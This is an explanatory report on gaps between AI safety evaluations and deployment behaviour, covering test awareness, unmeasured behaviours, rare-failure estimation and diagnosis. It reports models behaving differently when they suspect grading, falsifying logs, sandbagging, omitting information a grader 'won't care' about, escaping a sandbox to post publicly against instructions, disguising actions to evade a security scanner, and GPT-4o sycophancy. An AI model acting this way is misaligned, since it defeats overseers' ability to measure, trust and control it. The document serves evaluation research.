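A repeat of the experiment tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. In another, it faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs, and the other had learned that they reward honestly admitting failure. The difference in honesty between the two copies was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

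The method also produced sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. The grader gap on one coding feature was 86 points for an open model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

These results come from o3 before its safety training, so they don't describe the version OpenAI released. They also concern the model's beliefs about what graders reward, not about whether it is being tested. But they are good evidence that the third premise can be true of a model nobody designed to behave this way. A model that is honest because it expects honesty to be graded may score perfectly on an honesty test, but that score doesn't show that it will be honest when it expects no grading.

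### When recognition leaves behaviour unchanged

Models also often recognise a test and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which follows o3 through part of the same training, gives several examples. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a copy to a safety board that may deny it upgrades if it seems too interested in power. As training went on, the model reasoned more about who might be checking its answers, but by the end it misbehaved about as often as at the start. Anthropic reports that in Claude Opus 4.8, awareness of tests and reasoning about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects".

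This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a result merely because the model recognised the test, but it doesn't validate any particular result, because the effect differs between behaviours. Suppression barely changed deception in Mythos Preview but changed its cooperation with misuse. The metagaming study also cites earlier experiments in which o3's remarks about being in an alignment test did affect how often it misbehaved.

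An unchanged average can also hide changes in opposite directions. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it must obey every instruction, including dangerous ones, to pass. It then behaves worse in the test than in use, so r₁ is larger than r₀ and the test overstates the danger. If another part of the test makes the model behave unusually well, the two errors may cancel out in the average.

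### Awareness that doesn't appear in the text

Evaluators often rely on what a model writes about being tested. Apollo's preliminary testing of Opus 4.6 found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, according to the passage that Ivanov quotes. Test results are not necessarily more informative when a model seldom mentions tests.

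Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes the UK AI Security Institute's account of testing whether the model would undermine AI safety research while working as a research agent. Opus 5 never did so in the standard version, but it mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs, even though the institute had used new methods to make the scenarios realistic. In a second version, the institute gave the model the start of a transcript in which it was already undermining research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. It mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.8% of runs.

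But when the institute showed Opus 5 pairs of items and asked it which was from real deployment and which was a synthetic imitation, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The institute concludes that it can't be confident the good results represent behaviour in deployment, because a model may be able to act on its awareness without mentioning it, and there is some evidence that models can.

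Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 had to audit expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions included the thought that the grader "likely won't care", although neither the task nor anything the model wrote mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without the note.

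Anthropic found this striking case by searching transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The translation may also be wrong. Simpler tools can be wrong too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity) can detect the format of a prompt instead of the model's awareness of being tested. For example, if every test in the probe's training data looked like an exam, it may have learned to detect exam-style prompts.

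Even awareness that a model states outright is hard to measure consistently. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than other recent models, while data from another auditing tool suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness, and that reading a model's reasoning misses any awareness the model doesn't express there.

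When a model doesn't mention being tested, that isn't evidence that it failed to notice the test, or that it noticed and didn't say so. Opus 5's 95% and GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores both come from asking a direct question, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. An evaluator who has only the model's text can't tell whether it noticed, so a low rate of mentions shouldn't raise confidence in the result by much.

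### Why one correction factor is unsafe

The gap between test results and deployment behaviour that comes from test awareness depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Training can alter both, so evaluators can't correct every model's results by the same factor.

The o3 study recorded how two rates changed between a late stage of the capabilities training and the released model.

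| Test | Reasoning about oversight or scoring | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Both rates fell steeply in the first test and rose in the second, for the same model over the same period. A correction based on either test would have been wrong for the other. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the rates fell in the first test. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop mentioning oversight, in which case the correction should have grown as the visible signs of a problem disappeared.

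Training can also change test awareness by accident. OpenAI hadn't trained o3 on alignment tests, but during the capabilities training, the rate at which it mentioned such tests unprompted while taking them rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models became better at spotting signs of a test after training that made them more sycophantic. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than its predecessors did, while Claude Opus 5 mentioned them less than Sonnet 5, for reasons Anthropic says are unclear.

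Suppose the sixth version of the retailer's assistant misleads customers in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% when it does. It recognises 20% of the simulated customers as tests and never suspects a real one. The rate of misleading customers is then 1.8% in the test (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 2%) and 2% in deployment. The engineers conclude that they should multiply test results by 1.11 to estimate the deployed rate.

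The seventh version treats real customers no better, but it recognises 90% of the simulated ones and misleads only 0.1% of those it recognises. The test gives a rate of 0.29%, which the engineers correct to 0.32%. The deployed rate is still 2%, about six times their estimate, but they would probably believe the model had improved.

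## When the evaluation never looked for the behaviour

When the coverage assumption fails, there is no score for the behaviour that matters, whereas a failure of any of the other four assumptions makes the score misleading. If the retailer's test never gave the assistant a chance to disclose a customer's address, the engineers have no leak rate to correct, and they may assume the rate is zero. A launch report that lists low rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour looks reassuring even though it contains no information about a 21st.

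Evaluators can miss a behaviour because nobody has thought of it, because they know about it but don't measure it, or because it is too rare to appear in their sample. Only the last case gives them a measured rate, and because that rate is zero, multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began using a model built to work by itself for very long periods, they saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and safeguards.

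In one incident, an OpenAI model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public code repository. It was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, and it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

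In another case, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions. It tried to retrieve them, but a security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

OpenAI gives no rates, so its account doesn't show how often the model did such things. It's also debatable whether the behaviour was unforeseen, because people had named the general danger but the tests didn't cover the form it took. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already tested whether a Claude model would choose to move its weights or important information elsewhere. But they used multiple-choice questions with two options, and a model that picks the right option may still spend an hour looking for a way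 out of a sandbox.

The speedrun incident happened during an internal evaluation of how well the model could train another model. The run succeeded by that measure because the model found a significant improvement. Someone who read only the score would have learned nothing about the sandbox.

### What changes when runs get longer

Earlier models gave up when they met such obstacles, according to OpenAI, so evaluators had little reason to test them for hours. If a test stops after 30 minutes and the model needs an hour to find a weakness, even 10,000 runs will not reveal the problem.

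Longer runs also contain more actions, each of which can go wrong. If every action has the same independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in a run of k actions is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each action has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of going wrong, a run of 20 actions goes wrong 0.2% of the time and a run of 5,000 actions 39% of the time. If only the length of the run changed, evaluators could measure p in short runs and calculate the failure rate for longer ones.

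But p may change during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Suppose that after 1,000 actions the model forgets a restriction, and p rises to 1 in 1,000. A run of 5,000 actions then goes wrong 98% of the time, and no test that ends after 20 actions would detect this. A persistent model's attempts also aren't independent, because it can learn from each obstacle how to get around the next.

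The kind of failure can change too. Suppose the retailer's assistant may refund up to $50 without approval, and when a customer asks for $400, it issues eight refunds of $50. A grader that checks each refund against the limit will pass all eight, and its score of 100% is correct for individual refunds. The failure exists only in the sequence, which the retailer has no grader for. OpenAI draws the same lesson from the scanner incident, where each step could look acceptable by itself but nobody would have approved the outcome.

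### Searching for behaviours that nobody has listed

Evaluators can't write a grader for a behaviour nobody has thought of, but they can search transcripts for anything strange. The automated audit in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* does this. OpenAI's researchers worked out in advance how rare a new behaviour could be before the audit might miss it.

The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. For GPT-5.4, they had about 700,000 sampled replies from real use. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average in that sample, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, which they took as consistent with their prediction that no new misbehaviour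 would exceed that rate.

The guarantee would not cover a new behaviour as rare as extremist content, which graders flagged in only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies. A behaviour that rare would have appeared about six times in the sample, fewer than the ten the guarantee requires. The guarantee also assumes that the audit notices everything that appears ten times, which is largely untested. The main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, but that behaviour was fairly common.

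### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy was a well-known problem by 2025. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI still released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

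OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had gone through several checks before release.

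| Check | What it indicated |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality | Results generally looked good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

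The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI went with the good numbers over its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The blogger Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they have such doubts about half of all updates, the decision was more reasonable than it now looks.

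The A/B test deserved less trust than it got. Its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as an extra reward signal in training, so the test partly measured what the training had just encouraged. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Sycophancy could therefore improve a model's results in the test.

The update also combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Testing the combination didn't reveal the problem because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

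Measuring sycophancy is feasible. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often two open models gave sycophantic answers to 20 leading questions, using another model as judge. Even without an accurate forecast, a rough test in which the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one would have given OpenAI's testers some support for their unease.

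### Failures too rare for the sample

Even a developer that knows what to look for may not see it. As mentioned earlier, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

If a failure occurs once in every 10 million conversations, an evaluation would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

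If a failure with a true rate of one in ten million appears once in a sample of a million, the observed rate is ten times too high. The test therefore gives either zero or a rate at least ten times the true one, and no single correction factor can fix both results.

A request that a model answers safely in a test may also have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one answer to each, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

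A model judged which answers were harmful, and with so many answers its mistakes add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. The same judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo, so it must have made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's answers. Unless it was much less reliable on Llama's answers, most of the 74% comes from answers that were actually harmful.

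### Sampling risky cases on purpose

Developers can find rare failures with fewer tests by concentrating on the cases where failures are likely, as long as they then correct for having done so. If w_s is the share of real conversations that belong to group s, and p_s is the failure rate within that group, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Suppose the retailer's assistant leaks an address once in 10 million conversations, and only when a customer asks about someone else's order. One conversation in 1,000 is of that kind, so the leak rate within the group is 1 in 10,000. If the engineers run 100,000 test conversations of that kind, they should see about ten leaks. With 100,000 conversations sampled from ordinary traffic, they would have only a 1% chance of seeing one. Multiplying the leak rate in the tests (10/100,000) by the group's share of conversations (1/1,000) gives the correct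 overall rate of 1 in 10 million. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes this approach as future work for its own method.

Angell and colleagues make the model riskier instead of the inputs. They use activation steering to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and give each answer x a weight. Here p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, q(x) is the probability for the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not:

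$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and needed only about 500 answers to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

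Because these estimates take less compute, the researchers could also test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Testing only the original wording would have missed almost all of this risk.

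The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions and on models that don't reason before answering. They had to leave out of their main accuracy check any request for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, because they had nothing to compare the method's results with. The check therefore provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

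### Extrapolating to more questions

Testing each question thoroughly still leaves the questions that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how bad the worst question in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. For each question they estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow predictably with the number of questions. If Q(n) is roughly the highest probability to expect among n questions, then

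$$-\log_{10} Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

where c and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest test questions.

As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 questions produces the harmful answer one time in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in 10⁴. Using ten times as many questions has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 questions would produce the harmful answer about one time in 460 (an exponent of about 2.7), and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60 (about 1.8). A developer that asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would probably have seen no failures.

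Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was about a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been much further off. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, but a smaller experiment that accepted a wider range of harmful answers also gave accurate forecasts. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, and the largest simulated deployments were far smaller than real ones.

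The method also assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution. It can forecast what happens when people ask more questions of the same kind, but people who want to misuse a model change their questions when the old ones fail.

### Failures that come without warning

Several papers from 2026 divide one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one answer in ten is slightly toxic, one in ten of those is worse, and so on for six steps, the final event has a probability of one in a million, but the evaluator only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a chain, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models whose internals the evaluator can't see.

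The chain needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score would be the probability that the model eventually fails, given what it has done so far, but at the start of a run that probability is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Evaluators therefore have to use a cruder score, and many behaviours have no obvious one. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note that most behaviours, such as an agent trying to hack a website, either happen or don't.

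Xun and colleagues compared methods for producing realistic examples of rare behaviour. They generated a billion short answers from a very small model and looked for swear words, Chinese characters and other harmless stand-ins for real faults. No method produced realistic examples with few runs of the model. Methods that needed few runs, such as instructing or steering the model, stopped improving early. Training on real examples of the behaviour eventually did better, but only after about a million runs, because it required finding those examples first.

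On one question, the model's real profane answers were ordinary explanations containing a swear word, while a steered version produced gibberish containing one. Angell and colleagues got good results from steering, but they chose their settings carefully and could let the original model take over partway through an answer. Xun and colleagues found that similar blending made every method they tried it on more realistic. They also found that steering worked much better for some behaviours than for others.

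Checking any of these methods takes a lot of sampling, because the true rate has to come from ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 samples to establish one reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. That rate is based on 13 events, so chance alone could easily have made it a third too high or too low.

### When new capabilities defeat the correction

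Reweighting works only if the sample includes some of the cases in which the model fails. If the retailer's customers start asking about other people's orders 20 times as often, the engineers can replace the old share with the new one and get the right answer. But once the retailer lets its assistant send emails, the assistant can leak addresses in conversations that were harmless before. The group the engineers labelled risky then leaves out some risky conversations, and they can't tell from their old records which ones to add.

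*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* acknowledges that reweighting conversations with earlier models won't reveal the risks from a new model's capabilities if those conversations seldom called for them. For example, records of earlier models that gave up when a sandbox blocked them don't show what the long-running model would do after an hour of trying to get out.

Dangerous actions don't always start from dangerous requests. Xun and colleagues cite reports from September 2026 of AI agents that tried to hack government websites while working on ordinary data retrieval tasks. A developer that deliberately sampled risky requests would probably have left those tasks out.

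## Finding out which kind of gap it is

The retailer's engineers can't tell from the two rates, 90% in the test and 40% in deployment, whether the inputs, the grader or the system caused the gap. To find out, they have to vary one thing at a time and see how the score changes.

### The order of investigation

Saving the evidence comes first, because repairs and routine updates destroy it. Studying users comes last, because it costs the most.

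| Step | Result to look for | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save logs and versions | The gap opened on the day of a software change | Same system |
| 2. Confirm the gap | It vanishes after allowing for chance, grading errors and missing data | The measurement, not an assumption |
| 3. Run the old test cases through the live product | The score falls | Same system |
| 4. Replay live inputs in the test environment | The score falls | Representative inputs, unless step 6 changes the picture |
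| 5. Regrade test and live transcripts with one grader | The gap shrinks | Valid grading |
| 6. Add or remove signs of testing, with the task unchanged | Behaviour changes | Same behaviour under test |
| 7. Follow up with users | Problems remain in conversations that the grader passed, or a new kind of harm turns up | Valid grading, or coverage |

A positive result at one step shouldn't end the search, since several assumptions can fail at once.

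The engineers need to save transcripts and record the exact model, prompt, tools, settings and grader behind each score. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) describes maths-grading software that uses a cruder check if one component is missing. That check marks 0.5 as wrong when the answer key has ½. An incomplete installation therefore produced low accuracy without any warning, and anyone who had kept only the scores would have blamed the model.

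Records that seem unrelated to quality can help too. The 2026 Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning also stopped the product from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why users separately complained that their usage limits were running out too fast. A dated log of how much processing the product used might have shown which day the bug arrived, even while the engineers were struggling to reproduce it.

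Reading individual failures helps confirm the gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares AI agents on the same tasks in English and ten other languages. It sorts a sample of the failed runs into infrastructure faults, mistakes by the automatic checker, and real errors by the agent. A single newly started server could spoil most of the runs for a given language and skill, and correcting for such faults changed the earlier estimates more than any other revision. The retailer should likewise exclude crashes of its test servers from the test score, but it should still count crashes in the live rate, because a customer whose request crashes doesn't get a refund.

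Steps 3 and 4 swap the environment and the inputs separately, much as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. Replaying live inputs can skew the comparison, because a live conversation includes the assistant's earlier replies. If the live assistant confused a customer in its first message, the customer's next message will be harder to deal with, and a replay from that point gives the test system a problem that the live system created. The engineers can avoid this by replaying only the customer's first message, but then a person or another model has to play the customer for the rest of the conversation.

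### Regrading without changing two things at once

The scores from steps 3 and 4 are provisional until one grader has marked everything, because even a small change to a grader can affect them. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, an old and a new version of the grader marked one maths problem differently because the model had written two terms of a sum in a different order from the answer key. The problem appeared in six test sets, and the difference in marking changed each set's score by a point. OpenAI also recalculated the published test scores of its older model GPT-5 because the company's graders had since changed.

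Regrading with a different model can mislead if the grading procedure changes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) examined an exam system in which one AI model questions students in a chat and another grades them. A judge from a different model family regraded 40 attempts and gave exactly the same grade in only 35% of them, though 80% were within one grade. The new judge had also read each transcript as a whole, while the original grader built up its grade turn by turn. The disagreement remained when the original model read whole transcripts, so it came from the change in procedure rather than from a difference in the models' standards.

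A supposed behaviour can disappear from the results when the grader is improved. *Grading the Grader* (2026) looked for cases in which a data analysis agent's stated results differed from what its code had produced. One grading program flagged 46 such discrepancies in 153 tasks, and an improved version flagged none.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two sets are equally good because a grader gives them similar scores. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a small coding model with a version that further training had damaged. The difference an AI judge found between them shrank as the models were allowed more attempts at each problem, and it had almost vanished at 128 attempts. Before the retailer accepts a finding of "no difference", its engineers should mix in some conversations they know are bad and check that the grader catches them.

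### Signs of testing and what users do next

Swapping the inputs also changes the clues that a model might use to recognise a test. Suppose the assistant, running in the test environment, scores 90% on the retailer's own test cases but 80% on live requests. The live requests may be harder, or the retailer's test orders may all have numbers like TEST-0001 and the assistant may do better when it sees one. The engineers can find out by putting such numbers into the live requests and changing nothing else. If the score then rises from 80% to 88%, the signs of testing account for most of the ten-point gap.

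The source of the clues affects what the engineers can do about them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* uses records of real deployed tasks to separate recognition of a test caused by the environment from recognition caused by the task. An evaluator can remove a fake-looking order number, but a task that nobody would yet give to an AI system is suspicious however realistic its surroundings are. The institute thinks some awareness of this kind may be unavoidable in tests of high-stakes behaviour.

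If a gap remains even when the test and live conversations look alike in every way the engineers can check, they have to find out what happened to the customers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* recommends two comparisons for medical systems, and both apply here too. The first compares the decisions a model makes with those people make with its help, and the second compares the convenient measure of success with the outcome that matters. The retailer could phone 200 randomly chosen customers two weeks after conversations that the grader passed. If 60 of them are still waiting for their money, the grader is measuring the wrong thing. If one mentions having received a stranger's address, the engineers learn that the test didn't check for such leaks, though they learn almost nothing about how often leaks happen.

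### Solving the retailer's case

Suppose one grader has marked everything, the signs of testing make no difference, and customers agree with the grader. The remaining possible causes of the gap are the inputs and the environment, and the engineers have a score for each combination of the two.

| | Test inputs | Live inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | 90% | 80% |
| Live environment | 70% | 40% |

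The inputs account for either 10 or 30 points of the 50-point gap, depending on whether the engineers change the inputs or the environment first, and both calculations are correct. If they change the inputs first, the score falls from 90% to 80%, so the inputs account for 10 points and the environment for the other 40. If they change the environment first, the score falls from 90% to 70%, and changing the inputs then lowers it by another 30 points, to 40%.

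The reason is an interaction, which means that the effect of one change depends on the other. Live inputs alone cost 10 points and the live environment alone costs 20. If the effects simply added up, the two together would leave the score at 60%. It is 40%, so another 20 points go missing only when both changes are present:

$$40 - 70 - 80 + 90 = -20$$

The usual compromise is to average over the possible orders. Zhang, Singh and colleagues do this for models whose performance drops when the data change, in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022). The method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Write v for the points lost when a given set of things has changed, with I for inputs and E for environment. The share of the inputs is then

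$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) + \big(v(I,E) - v(E)\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[10 + (50-20)\big] = 20$$

and the environment gets the other 30. In effect, the average splits the 20 interacting points equally.

That split is fair, but it isn't the most useful thing to know, as the logs would show. Suppose the live order database is slow and fails on two look-ups in every nine. The test cases need one look-up each. So do half of live requests, but the other half are complicated and need eight. With a working database, the assistant resolves 90% of simple requests and 70% of complicated ones. With the slow one it resolves 70% of the simple requests (seven ninths of 90%), and for complicated requests the rate collapses:

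$$0.70 \times (7/9)^8 \approx 0.09$$

Half of 70% plus half of 9% is about 40%, which matches the observed rate. Repairing the database would therefore raise the live rate from 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 points, not 30. To predict the effect of a repair, the engineers should use the result for the combination it would produce, not the average.

### Why such breakdowns are approximate

The interaction combines four scores, so its sampling error is larger than that of a single score. The 95% margin of error on the 20-point interaction is about 16 points if each percentage comes from 100 separate cases, and about 5 points if each comes from 1,000.

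The work also grows quickly with the number of factors. Two factors can change in two orders, but five can change in 120, and there are 32 combinations of five factors to score. Zhang and colleagues use the exact calculation only when there are few factors, and approximations otherwise. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* suggests the simpler rule of treating an assumption as important if its contribution is large in several orders. By that rule the retailer's environment matters, since changing it lowers the score by at least 20 points in either order, while changing the inputs might lower it by as little as 10.

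A harder problem is that the same data can fit two different causes. Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which a model predicts y as a fixed multiple φ of x. In one world, y influences x, and the average of y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other world, x influences y, and it is the average of x that moves. The model's average squared error changes by the same amount in both:

$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2 - \mu_1^2)$$

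The cause is y in one case and x in the other, and the change in error alone doesn't show which. The retailer could have the same problem if its failed conversations contain more angry messages. Angry customers may be harder to help, or the assistant's failures may make customers angry. In the second case, the difference in inputs is a symptom of the gap, not a cause. Message times would help here, since the assistant can't have caused anger in a customer's first message.

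### The same requests with different results

The retailer could run its own experiments. An evaluator who has only past results from the test and from deployment can still ask whether the inputs changed or whether the same inputs now lead to different results. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this.

Let P be the original data and Q the new data, with R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the average error on inputs of type x in each. These can be compared only for inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared set, S, from inputs that are common in both P and Q. They train a program to guess which data set an input came from, and give more weight to the inputs that it can't place. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

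$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder mix of familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same inputs, different results}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

They tested it on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job. In each case they knew what was wrong, because they had set up the problem themselves.

| Training data | Harder mix | Same inputs, different results | Unfamiliar inputs | Remedy, and accuracy on the new data |
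|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, with education left out (used in Maryland) | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Add education: 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages: 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data: 69% → 80% |

The method found the right kind of change each time, but it was less good at choosing between remedies for a change in inputs. Unfamiliar inputs had the largest share in both cases about age, which would suggest collecting new data, but in one of them reweighting the old data was enough. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

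The Maryland case shows that the middle term can reflect differences in inputs that nobody recorded. Marylanders tend to have more education, but the model had no information about it, so people with the same recorded characteristics were more or less likely to have a job depending on the state. That difference can be mistaken for a change in how the world works. For an AI product, the middle term also covers a changed system, a different grader and a model that behaves differently when tested, so a large value narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify which one is responsible.

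In the retailer's case the method would give a misleading answer. Its test contains no complicated requests, so the shared set consists of simple ones, whose success rate falls from 90% to 70%. That puts 20 points down to different results on the same inputs and the remaining 30 down to unfamiliar inputs. But the slow database causes 20 of those 30 points. Nobody could discover this without replaying complicated requests with a working database. (If test and live inputs had nothing in common, the method wouldn't work at all.)

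Cai and colleagues also used the method to find out why a popular technique for satellite images had failed. The technique trains a model so that its internal representations of old and new images are similar. It reduced the accuracy loss from changed inputs from 7.4 percentage points to 1.7, but the loss from different results on the same inputs rose from zero to 5.3, and overall accuracy on the new images did not improve. Engineers who edit test cases until they resemble live traffic on some measure could likewise reduce the first kind of loss while increasing the second.

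A more recent method, *ShapShift* (2026), searches for a few subgroups whose changes best explain a shift in a model's average prediction, such as a rise in loan approvals. It could help an evaluator decide which kinds of input to compare, though it explains changes in predictions, not changes in errors.

### Patterns in past errors

The retailer's engineers now know that a slow database and complicated requests cause the gap, but they don't know which kind of gap it is. If the database was just as slow for the last six versions and customers sent the same mix of requests, subtracting 50 points has worked and may work again. If the database slowed down last week, the old correction no longer applies. The engineers can find out only from the record of past errors, where evaluators usually look for three patterns.

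A steady ratio between forecast and observed rates suggests a miscalibration. OpenAI's ratio for sexual content varied between models. The observed rate was 0.8 times the forecast for GPT-5.1, 2.3 times for GPT-5.2 and 1.2 times for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which suggests a cause that affects tool use more than ordinary conversation. A jump in the ratio from one model to the next suggests a cause in the new model, while a change during a single model's deployment suggests that the traffic or the product has changed. Evaluators have to measure more than once to see a change during deployment. OpenAI's check of GPT-5.4 covered a single window, from 7 to 21 days after release.

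An evaluation can be invalid even when the ratio of deployment to evaluation results is steady. For Volkswagen's diesels, the ratio of road to laboratory emissions would have been steady across cars of the same model, but the laboratory test was invalid. An unsteady overall ratio can also mislead when the only change is in the mix of categories.

Another sign of a miscalibration is that systems rank the same in use as they did in the test. If a test overstates every system by a similar amount, the best system in the test should also be the best in use. The ranking did not hold in METR's comparison of automated tests with maintainers' decisions, where GPT-5 had the second-longest time horizon of five models by one standard and tied for the shortest by the other.

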